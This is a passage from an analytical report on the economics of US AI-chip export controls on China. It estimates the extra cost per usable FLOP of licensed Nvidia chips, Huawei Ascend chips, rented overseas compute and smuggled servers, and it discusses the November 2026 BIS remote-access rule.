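- May: Reuters reported that Washington had approved sales to 10 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, puts the allowance at up to 100,000 chips for each company, most of which must stay outside the mainland.
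- July: Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In the same month, The Information reported that Chinese officials were prepared to let in limited numbers for training, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total.
- August: ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries.
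- August to October: Nvidia sold the $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips mentioned earlier, about 2 per cent of the $115.8 billion that Nvidia took in that quarter.
- November: Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping and had no current plans to resume.

At $30,000 to $40,000 each, $2.4 billion buys 60,000 to 80,000 chips, and the tariff on them would be at most $600 million. This is hard to reconcile with the report of 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which would be worth $18 billion even at the lower price. Nvidia may not yet have counted most of those chips as sales, some may have arrived by other routes, or the figure may be wrong. Chips in storage do no useful work, and Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that Hong Kong lacks the power to run the licensed chips that have to stay there. In the cost formula, T is zero for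 an idle chip, so its cost per usable FLOP is infinite.

### Workstation cards in late 2026

After the H20 and chips with similar bandwidth came to require an export licence, Nvidia's next products for China used slower memory. One is the RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card for professional desktop computers. HardverFokusz.hu's *Milliárdos Nvidia-rendelés Kínából* (2026) lists it at about $11,400 with 84 gigabytes of GDDR7, the memory used in gaming cards, instead of the H20's high-bandwidth memory. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had more than 3 million of the cards on order in October, with a combined list price of over $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026).

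The export limit sets a minimum for the card's wedge. To stay below a TPP of 4,800, a card must perform fewer than 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. A B300 performs 4,500 trillion, so a buyer needs at least 7.5 cards to match it. Those cards cost $85,500, while one B300 costs $53,000. For training, w is at least 2.7, assuming IFP's cost shares, a network that grows with the number of cards, and an unchanged electricity bill. The real figure is probably higher, since 7.5 cards need more power and more server parts than one B300.

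Few buyers can get the card at its list price. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, reports that Nvidia might fill only 5 to 10 per cent of the orders. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* later reported orders of $70 billion, of which Nvidia could supply 1 per cent. At list price, $70 billion buys about 6 million cards, so 1 per cent is 60,000 cards, which together have at most the peak performance of 8,000 B300s. The orders probably overstate demand, because a company that expects to receive a small fraction of its order has a reason to ask for more than it needs. Even so, a wedge calculated from the list price is too low for a company that has to look elsewhere for its next chip.

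### Easy evasion or lasting dependence

The claim that compliant chips make the controls nearly costless to evade fits the first year well but the later chips less well. In that first year, the A800 and H800 gave Chinese companies almost everything the rule was supposed to deny them. After 2023, no chip Nvidia could sell without a licence came near the best chips for training, and the two later chips with low wedges, the B30A and the H200, depended on a political decision. The H20 escaped the controls for work limited by memory bandwidth until BIS acted against that chip by name.

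Low wedges matter more if sales are large. IFP estimated that with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would acquire 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026. If China bought B30As in proportion to its share of Nvidia's sales before the controls, the ratio would fall to 4.0 at most. Both figures are projections, and the second assumes that Chinese buyers would want the chips and that Beijing would let them buy them. H200 sales in 2026 show how far actual sales can fall short.

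Supporters of chip sales to China argue that American chips satisfy demand that would otherwise help Huawei grow, and so keep Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers. In the model, the United States would accept a lower wedge now so that the wedge would be higher if it later stopped selling. IFP replies that Huawei's output depends on its access to chipmaking equipment and memory, and that Chinese companies already want more chips than Huawei can make. IFP puts Huawei's production in 2025 at 1 to 4 per cent of the American total. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's sales take few customers from it. Beijing can also reserve part of the market for domestic chips, whatever Washington allows.

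The dependence argument is stronger for software. Developers who write for Nvidia's chips spend less time fixing Huawei's software, which IFP describes as prone to malfunction. But IFP also notes that the Chinese government has already made DeepSeek work with Huawei, even though DeepSeek owned Nvidia chips, and that a training run failed as a result. The orders for workstation cards suggest that Chinese companies still want Nvidia products even when the legal ones are poor value for training, so the United States may not need to sell them good chips to keep them interested.

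Dependence also gives Washington less leverage than it might seem, because chips already in China keep working after sales stop. IFP estimates that Nvidia had produced about 1.46 million H20s by the end of 2025. The licence requirement of April 2025 made new ones hard to get, but those already bought kept running at the same cost.

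## Chinese-made chips as a substitute

In the earlier supply-curve example, the buyer got half its computing from Chinese-made chips at an invented wedge of 2.0. Data from 2026 allow a rough estimate of the real wedge for Huawei's Ascend chips, which make up most of China's domestic AI chips.

### The cost of a usable FLOP on Ascend chips

Companies still buy Huawei's Ascend 910C, though it is no longer Huawei's newest chip, and several teams have published measurements of training on it. Each card contains two dies, each with a peak of about 353 trillion 16-bit operations per second. In *HyperParallel-FSDP*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) report training a model with 505 billion weights on 384 of these cards at 19.1 per cent utilisation. The chips spent 31 per cent of each training step waiting for data from one another. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilisation of 21 per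 cent in steady running for Nvidia's B300, which has a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion operations per second.

Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) puts the price of a 910C at just over 110,000 yuan ($16,400). The table compares the two chips over four years and excludes the costs of buildings, staff and interest.

| Four-year cost per chip | Nvidia B300 | Ascend 910C |
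|---|---|---|
| Chip | $53,000 | $16,400 |
| Rest of the server | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Network | $16,000 | $4,600 |
| Electricity | $6,000 | $3,200 |
| Total | $83,000 | $32,200 |
| Usable FLOP in four years | 6.0 × 10²² | 1.7 × 10²² |
| Cost of 10¹⁸ usable FLOP | $1.39 | $1.89 |

The wedge is 1.89 / 1.39, or about 1.4. ChinaTalk used a different method, but its figures for Huawei's system give a similar wedge of 1.3.

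The peak speeds are reliable, and so are the two utilisation rates, at least for those training runs. The chip prices are less certain. The 910C's comes from unnamed people who know what Huawei charges, and the B300's comes from press reports in 2025. The 910C's power draw of 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, is a guess, but doubling it would raise w only to 1.5. The cost of the rest of the server is also a guess, based on Nvidia's older machines. The table's most important guess is that the cost of the network grows with total performance. If it grew with the number of chips instead, w would be 1.8.

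Utilisation can change the result even more. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), from the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, reports 11.7 per cent utilisation for a 1.6-trillion-weight DeepSeek model on 910C cards with openly available software, and 34.2 per cent after the institute's engineers tuned that software. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports 30 per cent on about 6,000 Ascend chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends aiming for more than 40 per cent for training in general. The next table shows w for several combinations.

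| Utilisation of the 910C | w with the B300 at 21 per cent | w with the B300 at 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 11.7 per cent | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 19.1 per cent | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 34.2 per cent | 0.8 | 1.4 |

The 0.8 figure compares a carefully tuned Huawei system with an Nvidia system that reached only half the recommended utilisation, so it is not evidence that Huawei's chips are the better buy. When both systems run about equally well, w is about 1.4 in both columns. All these figures are for 16-bit training. A B300 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and the 910C has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so w could reach 2.7 for a developer who trains in 8 bits.

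Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT is harder to assess because its price is uncertain. Reuters reports quotes above 250,000 yuan, or about $37,000, after a rise of 20 to 50 per cent in two months. But *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (AsiaAI.FYI, 2026) puts a reported order for 160,000 of the chips at an estimated $2.56 billion, or $16,000 each. Huawei announced a peak of about 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second for the 950 series, so a buyer needs 4.5 chips to match one B300. Those chips cost 3.2 times as much as a B300 at the higher price and 1.4 times as much at the lower price, excluding the extra servers and networking.

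The 950DT has the same memory bandwidth as Nvidia's H20, 4 terabytes per second, according to 观察者网's *华为、寒武纪等被曝对AI芯片涨价，部分产品两个月内涨幅达到20%至50%*. At the price Reuters reported, memory bandwidth for serving users costs about three times as much with 950DTs as it did with H20s before the US required a licence for them.

A company may still buy the chip at a high price. 中财网's *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) reports that each 950DT running DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model brings in 117.9 yuan an hour. At that rate, a chip bought for 250,000 yuan would earn back its price in about 2,100 hours, or three months of continuous use, though electricity and other costs would lengthen the period.

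A second comparison is the 690, a chip from the Beijing designer Cambricon. 观察者网 cites a broker's estimate that it performs more than 700 trillion 16-bit operations per second, almost exactly the peak of a 910C card. Reuters' sources gave no price for the 690, and no measured utilisation is available. If it matched the 910C in utilisation and in every cost except the chip's price, its wedge would be about 1.4 at 110,000 yuan and 1.9 at 200,000 yuan. Each further 10,000 yuan adds about 0.06 to the wedge.

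American controls also raise the cost of these chips. Since the United States restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory in December 2024, Chinese chipmakers have bought more of it on the grey market, typically at several times the price elsewhere, according to Reuters. At the 910C's price at the start of 2026, about 90,000 yuan, w would have been about 1.2 instead of 1.4. But some of the increase since then comes from a worldwide memory shortage, which raises Nvidia's costs as well.

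### Moving software away from CUDA

Programs written with CUDA, Nvidia's programming tools for its own chips, do not run on Ascend chips. Engineers have to rewrite each program's kernels, the small routines that do most of the arithmetic, and reorganise how the chips share the work. Until they finish, poor software keeps utilisation low, which raises the buyer's cost per unit of effective compute.

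*SLAI T-Rex* shows how much software tuning can matter. DeepSeek's V4 models save computation with sparse attention, which uses only selected parts of the preceding text. On the 910C, the sparse attention routines took about a quarter of the computing time, but the arithmetic units were mostly idle while data was being located and moved. Rewriting such routines and reorganising the work across chips almost tripled utilisation, so each card did the work of 2.93 untuned ones.

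The total cost of this software work depends little on how many chips the buyer has. A company that spends F on software and uses it on N chips adds F/N to the cost of each chip. If 100 engineers work for two years at $250,000 a year each, F is $50 million. Adding F/N to the $32,200 for a 910C gives the following wedges.

| Chips | Software cost per chip | w |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $50,000 | 3.5 |
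| 10,000 | $5,000 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | $500 | 1.4 |

Tuning can still pay for itself on a fairly small cluster. A tuned card that replaces 2.93 untuned ones saves about $62,000, so a company that spends $50 million on tuning recovers it at about 800 cards. A start-up with 100 cards would do better to wait for someone else's code.

That code is becoming available. DeepSeek has released the software it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026). Huawei said in September that its customers had deployed more than 1,000 of its 910C supernodes, which are large groups of closely linked chips (TechNode, *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode*, 2026). If each had 384 cards, as in the systems used by Sun and colleagues and in *SLAI T-Rex*, $50 million of shared software would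 cost about $130 a card.

Part of the expense recurs, because a new model design or a new chip requires new kernels. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, also found that Huawei's 950PR comes in many variants with different numbers of cores and amounts of memory, some of which may need separate tuning. But AI may make the work cheaper. The Shenzhen engineers used an AI agent to optimise kernels, and *ForgeTrain* (2026) describes training software that AI helped to write for both Nvidia and Ascend chips.

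### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how interchangeable different chips are in practice. It is the percentage change in the ratio of quantities bought when the ratio of prices changes by 1 per cent. If Ascend chips became 1 per cent cheaper relative to Nvidia's and companies then bought 3 per cent more of them relative to Nvidia's, σ would be 3.

Economists often assume that σ is constant and combine the prices of the different chips, pᵢ, into one cost index:

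P = (Σ aᵢ pᵢ^(1−σ))^(1/(1−σ))

The weights aᵢ reflect how useful buyers find each chip. In this formula, each chip's share of the sum in brackets equals its share of spending. If a chip with a share s disappears, 1 − s of the sum is left, and the index rises by a factor of

(1 − s)^(−1/(σ−1))

This is the lost-variety correction mentioned earlier, applied in the table to a chip that accounted for 90 per cent of spending before the controls. The last column shows the result if buyers can still get the chip at twice the price, for example from smugglers.

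| σ | Chip unavailable | Chip available at twice the price |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 10 | 1.8 |

The rise in the index depends overwhelmingly on σ when the chip is unavailable, but hardly at all when it is available at twice the price, because the index can then at most double. A smuggling or rental route therefore protects buyers most when domestic chips are poor substitutes.

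The formula works only if σ is above 1. At 1 or below, buyers could not do without the chip, and its loss would make the index infinite. The formula also assumes that σ is the same for every pair of chips, buyers chose freely when they spent 90 per cent of their money on the lost chip, and the prices of the other chips stay the same. The last assumption did not hold in 2026. If the prices of all the remaining chips rise by 22 per cent, as the 910C's did, the factor at σ = 5 rises from 1.8 to 2.2. Limits on the output of Chinese factories would raise it further.

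The evidence on σ for AI chips is indirect. 中财网 cites analysts who expect Chinese developers to serve users on Ascend chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training, which suggests that σ is higher for serving users than for training. Training on Ascend is possible, since *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (2025), by China Telecom and Huawei, describes models trained entirely on Ascend chips, the largest with more than a trillion weights. This shows that buyers can switch, but not how much they switch when prices change. Better software should raise σ over time, so an estimate from 2024 could be too low for 2027.

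Buying patterns are also hard to interpret because governments on both sides have restricted what buyers can choose. Reuters reports that ByteDance buys from Huawei, Cambricon and the smaller Iluvatar CoreX, which is doubling its deliveries to ByteDance to 100,000 chips this year. ByteDance may find that each chip suits different work, or it may be taking whatever it can get. An analyst can estimate σ only from buyers who had a choice at known prices.

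### Beijing's pressure and the budgets for 2027

According to Reuters, Beijing is pressing companies to replace Nvidia's products with Chinese ones. A company that buys a Chinese chip for this reason pays an extra cost imposed by its own government. Suppose the wedge is 1 for the best American chip without controls, 1.5 for a licensed American chip and 2.0 for a Chinese one. American controls then account for only the rise from 1 to 1.5, and Beijing's pressure accounts for the rest. But if the American controls didn't exist, Beijing's pressure alone would raise the wedge from 1 to 2.0, doubling the company's costs. The two governments' shares of the wedge therefore depend on which policy the analyst removes first.

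Sales figures combine both effects. Nvidia's sales in China can fall because Washington refuses licences or because Beijing discourages purchases, and Huawei's sales can rise in either case. Attributing the whole shift to American controls would therefore overstate their effect. Treating it as a free response to prices would also overestimate σ, because companies were instructed to switch.

The companies' own plans can help when the timing points to one cause. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began revising their 2027 budgets after Washington restricted the renting of chips abroad in November, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), which carries a Reuters report based on four unnamed people:

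- Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan ($4.5 billion) on Nvidia chips in 2027. It is considering moving up to half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia chips and related hardware to domestic suppliers. Huawei is likely to remain the largest of these, and some of the money may go to Enflame, a chipmaker that Tencent backs.
- Alibaba had planned to spend more than Tencent on Nvidia hardware abroad. It is moving part of that budget to domestic chips and intends to spend more on T-Head, its own chip unit.
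- ByteDance plans to spend more on chips of its own design and to continue buying from Huawei and Cambricon.

None of the three has decided how much to move, because they are waiting to see how strictly Washington enforces the rule. At the prices Reuters reported, half of Tencent's 30 billion yuan would buy about 136,000 of the 910C cards or 60,000 950DTs. But the same people doubt that Chinese factories can meet the demand.

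Total AI investment by Chinese cloud companies is also likely to slow, and one person expects Tencent's overall spending to fall in 2027. In the simple demand model, that would point to an elasticity of compute demand above 1. But companies may also be spending less because they cannot find enough chips to buy.

### Whether denial narrows the wedge later

Critics of export controls argue that denied buyers and their suppliers develop better substitutes, which shrinks the wedge over time. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests part of this argument on an earlier American rule. In 2007 BIS restricted exports to China of goods with both civilian and military uses. After a review, it removed 18 of the 77 product categories in its draft and controlled the other 59.

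The economists used data for 2001 to 2013 to compare Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products before 2007 with firms that had imported only the 18 left-out products, and measured how the difference between the two groups changed after the rule. This removes lasting differences between firms. They also adjusted for changes in each county and for how fast each firm had been growing. The value of the affected firms' imports of controlled goods from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent relative to the comparison group. Their imports of those goods from the whole world fell by 55.4 per cent, so other foreign suppliers made up only part of the loss.

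Research spending at the affected firms rose by 49.1 per cent relative to the comparison group, and patent applications rose by 41.3 per cent. The increase was concentrated in firms not owned by the state. Their applications in technologies related to the controlled goods rose by 65.1 per cent, but their other applications also rose, by 41.6 per cent, so the firms did more than copy the goods they could no longer import. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods filed more than four times as many related patents as before. Huawei and Cambricon are in a similar position.

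The design is stronger than a simple before-and-after comparison, but BIS chose the 18 left-out products by considering their military value, the size of American exports and whether other countries sold them, not at random. If Beijing gave more research support to the militarily important industries after 2007, some of the effect attributed to the export rule would come from that support. The economists got similar results when they matched firms with similar characteristics, but matching cannot fully account for support that began later.

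A larger problem is that more research and more patents do not show that the substitutes became cheaper or better, as a narrower wedge would require. The 2007 study does not measure a cost like w. The AI controls also cover chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, so a Chinese chipmaker may have a better design and still be unable to manufacture it cheaply. For buyers of controlled chips, some of the extra research may be work on software they would not otherwise have needed.

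Nvidia's chips also improve by nearly 50 per cent a year in performance per dollar, according to Epoch AI's figures. If Chinese chips improve at the same rate, w does not change. If they improve by 60 per cent a year while Nvidia's improve by 50 per cent, a wedge of 1.8 falls to 1.3 after five years. The findings for 2007 make a faster Chinese rate more plausible, but the price rises of 2026 have raised the wedge.

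## Renting chips in data centres abroad

Before the rule of November 2026, Chinese companies that rented chips abroad sent their data and programs over the internet to data centres in countries such as Malaysia and Japan, and received the results the same way. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes several such arrangements. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre to train AI systems for finance and science. Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 B200 chips, and Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

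Because the chips never entered China, their owner could buy them at the ordinary price, without a smuggler's markup. The renter paid roughly the world rental price, plus the extra costs of working remotely and under the threat of new controls.

### What renters paid

The Japanese provider was Datasection, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*, which cites a report in Barron's. An article carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange, says that most of the 15,000 chips are under three-year contracts. At $1.2 billion, Tencent would be paying $3.04 per chip per hour. The same article says Datasection agreed to buy one batch of 5,000 B200s for $272 million, backed by a three-year contract worth $406 million, which works out to $3.09 per chip per hour.

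Rates for 2026 look similar. Datasection expected revenue of 15.9 billion yen, or about $100 million, in the financial year to March 2027 from 5,000 B300s near Tokyo, according to w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions*. That would be about $3 per chip per hour if all the chips ran from the start of July, when the first were due to come online, and more if many started later.

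The hardware for the B200 contract cost $54,400 per chip, or $2.07 an hour over three years. The remaining $1.02 of the hourly fee has to cover electricity, the building, staff, interest and Datasection's profit, which leaves little room for a surcharge on Chinese customers. If a tenth of the fee were such a surcharge, w would be 1.11 for a company that would have rented its chips anyway.

A company as large as Tencent might have bought its own chips if the controls had allowed it. For such a company, the provider's profit is also a cost of the controls. If hardware makes up 70 per cent of an owner's costs, as in the first worked example, and lasts four years, owning a B200 costs about $2.22 an hour, and w is 3.09 / 2.22, or 1.4. Interest at 8 per cent on the hardware raises the owner's cost to $2.54 and lowers w to 1.2.

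Sending data abroad costs very little. The 17 trillion tokens in the earlier example of a training run take up about 70 terabytes, so at an assumed $100 per terabyte, the transfer would add $7,000 to a $100 million run. During training, the chips exchange data with one another inside the data centre, and the developer in China only needs to start the job and check on it. It is therefore doubtful that long-distance delays prevent large-scale training on rented chips, although ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* suggests that they probably do. Chinese restrictions on sending users' data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle, as a reader commented under the article.

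Contract risk also widens the price wedge. Tan reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years, during which Washington could cut them off. If a renter pays six months' fees in advance on a three-year contract and sees a one-in-five chance of losing the money, the expected loss is about 3 per cent of the contract's value. The provider takes a risk too, because Datasection needs two years of fees to recover what it paid for the B200s.

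Before November 2026, compliance cost little because providers did not need a licence to serve Chinese customers. According to Tan, most providers said they did not monitor what customers ran on their chips.

### How much computing Chinese firms rented

No public register records who rents which chips. ChinaTalk estimated the total by assigning a range to each known cluster and to less well-documented groups of data centres, then repeatedly drawing values from those ranges in a simulation. It also allowed for unreported clusters. The median was about 1.03 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100s with the same total peak performance), and the range was 600,000 to 1.8 million. The largest source of uncertainty was a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia.

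*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million. The lower figure comes from reported deals. The upper figure is King's estimate of all the capacity available to rent anywhere, excluding what the leading American AI companies use. King thinks the true number is probably close to 670,000. Both estimates appeared by May 2026, so they leave out anything Chinese companies added in the second half of the year.

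On ChinaTalk's figures, rented chips made up more than a third of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents available to Chinese companies, and exceeded Chinese chipmakers' total output. They added about 56 per cent to the computing power China had at home. King says a million H100-equivalents would add at least 80 per cent, which implies a smaller estimate of the chips inside China than ChinaTalk's.

BIS decided how many H200s each Chinese company could import, but King notes that BIS did not limit how many chips a company could use through the cloud, including Blackwell chips that no Chinese company could buy.

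### The rule of 19 November 2026

Under the interim final rule, a company needs a licence to export advanced AI chips, or to transfer them within or between foreign countries, if it knows that they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain customers. These customers are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the sum of the TPP scores of the chips those customers use.

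Morrison Foerster and Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, describe further provisions:

- Linked sites count as one. The rule applies this to data centres that are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.
- A supplier cannot avoid the rule by building American chips into foreign-made equipment.
- A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold after it receives its chips also comes under the rule.
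- Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.
- Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, except for companies with American headquarters that file monthly reports.

BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. The text of the rule, quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, also gives the narrower purpose of making it harder for companies from the listed countries to train advanced models on American chips.

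The licensing threshold is low. An H100's peak of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second gives it a TPP of about 15,800, so a data centre can provide up to 757 of them without a licence. The B300's TPP is highest for 4-bit operations, at about 60,000, twice the estimate for the B30A, so 200 chips, or 25 ordinary servers, reach the threshold.

Counting the 4-bit score makes the threshold stricter for newer chips. A company that trains with 8-bit numbers gets 40 per cent less peak performance from 200 B300s than from 757 H100s, so it has a reason to rent the older model. At 40 per cent utilisation, 757 H100s can do about 2.4 × 10²⁴ usable FLOP in three months, so they would need more than ten years to complete the 10²⁶ FLOP run in the earlier example.

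INF Tech's 2,300 chips are about seven times the threshold, but Tan considers them far too few to train a new frontier model and suitable only for adapting an existing one. The rule therefore affects companies well below the frontier as well as those at it.

### A price that depends on quantity

The wedge on rented chips now depends on how many a Chinese company wants to connect. A company that needs a few hundred can still pay close to the world price, but one that needs thousands in the same place must find a provider with a licence, which BIS may refuse, or use another route.

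The earlier illustrative wedges were 1.1 for renting and 2.0 for the next route. If a free buyer pays 1 per H100 per month, a month of training on 750 rented chips costs 825. If the company wants 800 chips and cannot get a licence, it has to run the whole job by the other route for 1,600, which is 94 per cent more money for 7 per cent more computing. It would do better to rent 750 chips and train for 7 per cent longer.

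The same choice exists for larger jobs. A company that would have trained on 3,000 chips for three months could use 750 for a year and pay 55 per cent as much. This is worthwhile if the saving exceeds what a nine-month delay would cost the business. A frontier run would take ten years this way, which is too long, so the developer has to get a licence, pay the higher price or give up the run.

If BIS granted a quarter of applications from large renters, their average wedge would be about 1.8. Renters whose applications were granted would face a wedge of 1.1 and the rest would face 2.0, but all of them would have to wait for a decision.

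Work that a company can divide faces a much weaker limit. To answer users' requests, it could rent 200 B300s at each of many unconnected data centres. To train one model, it would have to connect the sites, which risks making them count as one. The example run on 30,000 H100-class chips would need about 40 sites, each below the threshold. Methods for training one model across distant data centres have matured rapidly since 2023, according to a RAND report summarised in the chip newsletter *Weekly*. It is unclear whether sites with different owners would count as linked if only their customer connected them.

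Even small users may have trouble, depending on how BIS adds up their use. Morrison Foerster describes a threshold for the computing that a data centre provides to "companies" from the listed countries, while Wiley's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, refers to "an entity". If the total covers all of a site's Chinese customers, ten start-ups with 80 H100s each would together exceed the threshold. The provider might then charge extra for the limited capacity below the threshold, or turn Chinese customers away to avoid the paperwork. Morrison Foerster expects how use is added up to be a main subject of the public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

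### Nvidia's limit and the displaced chips

Nvidia had begun to restrict this business before the rule appeared. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported on 9 November that Nvidia's cloud partners abroad faced a 51 per cent quota for non-Chinese customers, which leaves at most 49 per cent of a partner's capacity for Chinese companies. A provider with 10,000 chips, all rented to Chinese customers, would have to add about 10,400 chips for other customers or give up some of its Chinese business.

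A quota of this kind raises the price for Chinese renters if other customers are hard to find. Suppose the provider has to offer other customers a discount of 30 cents an hour to fill its data centre. To earn the same average rate as before, it must charge Chinese customers 31 cents more, which raises their wedge by about 0.1 on a fee of $3.09. If other customers are plentiful, the quota doesn't raise the price, but it still limits how much Chinese customers can rent.

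Within days of the rule taking effect, owners of chips meant for Chinese renters were looking for other users. *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers offered thousands of B300s, and that one told the marketplace GPU Mart it was selling because of the rule. Data centres in Asia tried to rent spare capacity to American customers, and rental prices dipped. Nvidia reportedly stopped shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

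AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts the cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule at $12.58 billion and reports that banks have paused related loans. The chips in ChinaTalk's median estimate would cost about $11 billion a year to rent if they were all B200s at $3.09 an hour, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The SemiAnalysis total may include several years of fees for each contract and data centres that had not yet been built.

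Ending these rentals affects both prices in the wedge. If free buyers can rent a B200 for $2.90 an hour instead of $3.09, the wedge rises by almost 7 per cent for a Chinese company whose own costs have not changed. The companies that lose their rented chips also compete for smuggled servers, whose price in China was already rising sharply before the rule.

### Whether the rule will hold

Some doubt that BIS can enforce the rule. Tan, writing before BIS issued it, said a Chinese company can evade such controls by renting through a shell company, disguising its location or splitting a job across several clusters. BIS is already stretched by its checks on physical shipments, so cloud providers would have to do most of the enforcement work. One known case supports these doubts. Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud.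 An article quoted in *Weekly* says this came to light only when Reuters journalists searched Chinese procurement documents.

A frontier cluster is harder to hide than a few servers rented by a university. It needs Nvidia's cooperation, hundreds of millions of dollars in finance and a customer able to pay, and the rule gives suppliers a reason to investigate that customer. Companies have halted shipments and loans even though BIS has not yet punished anyone. But large purchases do not guarantee scrutiny. Johnson reports that Megaspeed, which American policymakers are now investigating, made deals worth $12 billion for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China.

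Tan points out that sales to companies operating in the United States are not exports, even if the buyer has a foreign parent, so BIS has few means of controlling who uses American data centres. The November rule also relies on controlling exports and transfers abroad. Chinese companies might therefore move their rentals to the United States, though Tan thinks they have preferred other countries because American agencies can more easily collect intelligence at home.

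The legal objection to the rule is that BIS regulates the movement of goods, and a remote login does not move any. Gear Live describes this argument and notes that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to settle the matter, by 369 votes to 22, in January 2026. The Senate had not voted on it by the summer. Defenders of the rule can reply that it controls the chip instead of the login. Tan wrote in May that BIS already had authority to attach conditions to chip exports, and a licence that depends on the chip's final use is such a condition.

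That reply is stronger for new chips than for those already installed abroad. Under the rule, existing data centres that continue without a licence after the 90 days will "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a provider that plans to buy Nvidia's next generation, but a weaker one to a provider content to run its present chips until they wear out. Morrison Foerster calls the rule's claims about the legal status of past rentals contestable. A procedural challenge is also possible because BIS, citing the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, skipped the usual notice and comment period.

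Nvidia objects on commercial grounds. It told Barron's that the export rules were designed to let approved firms build clouds outside controlled countries, and that winning their business helps maintain American leadership. Tan adds that the cost of checking customers could push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips. This is unlikely in the short run because Chinese suppliers have few chips to export. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said she expected results to stay strong because demand far exceeded supply. If she is right, Nvidia can sell the chips elsewhere, and data centres in Southeast Asia built for Chinese customers will bear most of the loss.

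China could also retaliate. When the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, and the two governments then suspended both measures. Tan notes that China still makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, which the American defence industry needs. Similar retaliation against the new rule could lead the United States to relax it.

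Some of the leverage from rented chips also disappears once Washington uses it. Chips sold to China keep running after exports stop, but a provider abroad can cut off a tenant at once. Tan reports the argument that the United States should save this power for a more dangerous moment, because Chinese companies that lose their rented chips will invest in replacements that Washington cannot switch off. Supporters of the rule answer that waiting also has a drawback, because Chinese companies keep the models they train on rented chips after the rental ends. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, as saying that China had exploited such loopholes for years.

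## Smuggled chips and the grey-market price

A Chinese company that cannot import Nvidia's best chips or rent enough of them abroad may still be able to buy them from smugglers. In early December 2026, dealers in China were asking about $3 million for a server with eight B300 chips, which costs about $550,000 in the United States. The grey-market premium, meaning the price in China divided by the price in an open market, was therefore about 5.5. If servers make up 70 per cent of a free buyer's costs, a company that pays $3 million faces a wedge of about 4.1. A year earlier, the premium was about 1.2 and the wedge about 1.1.

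### The price of a B300 server in China

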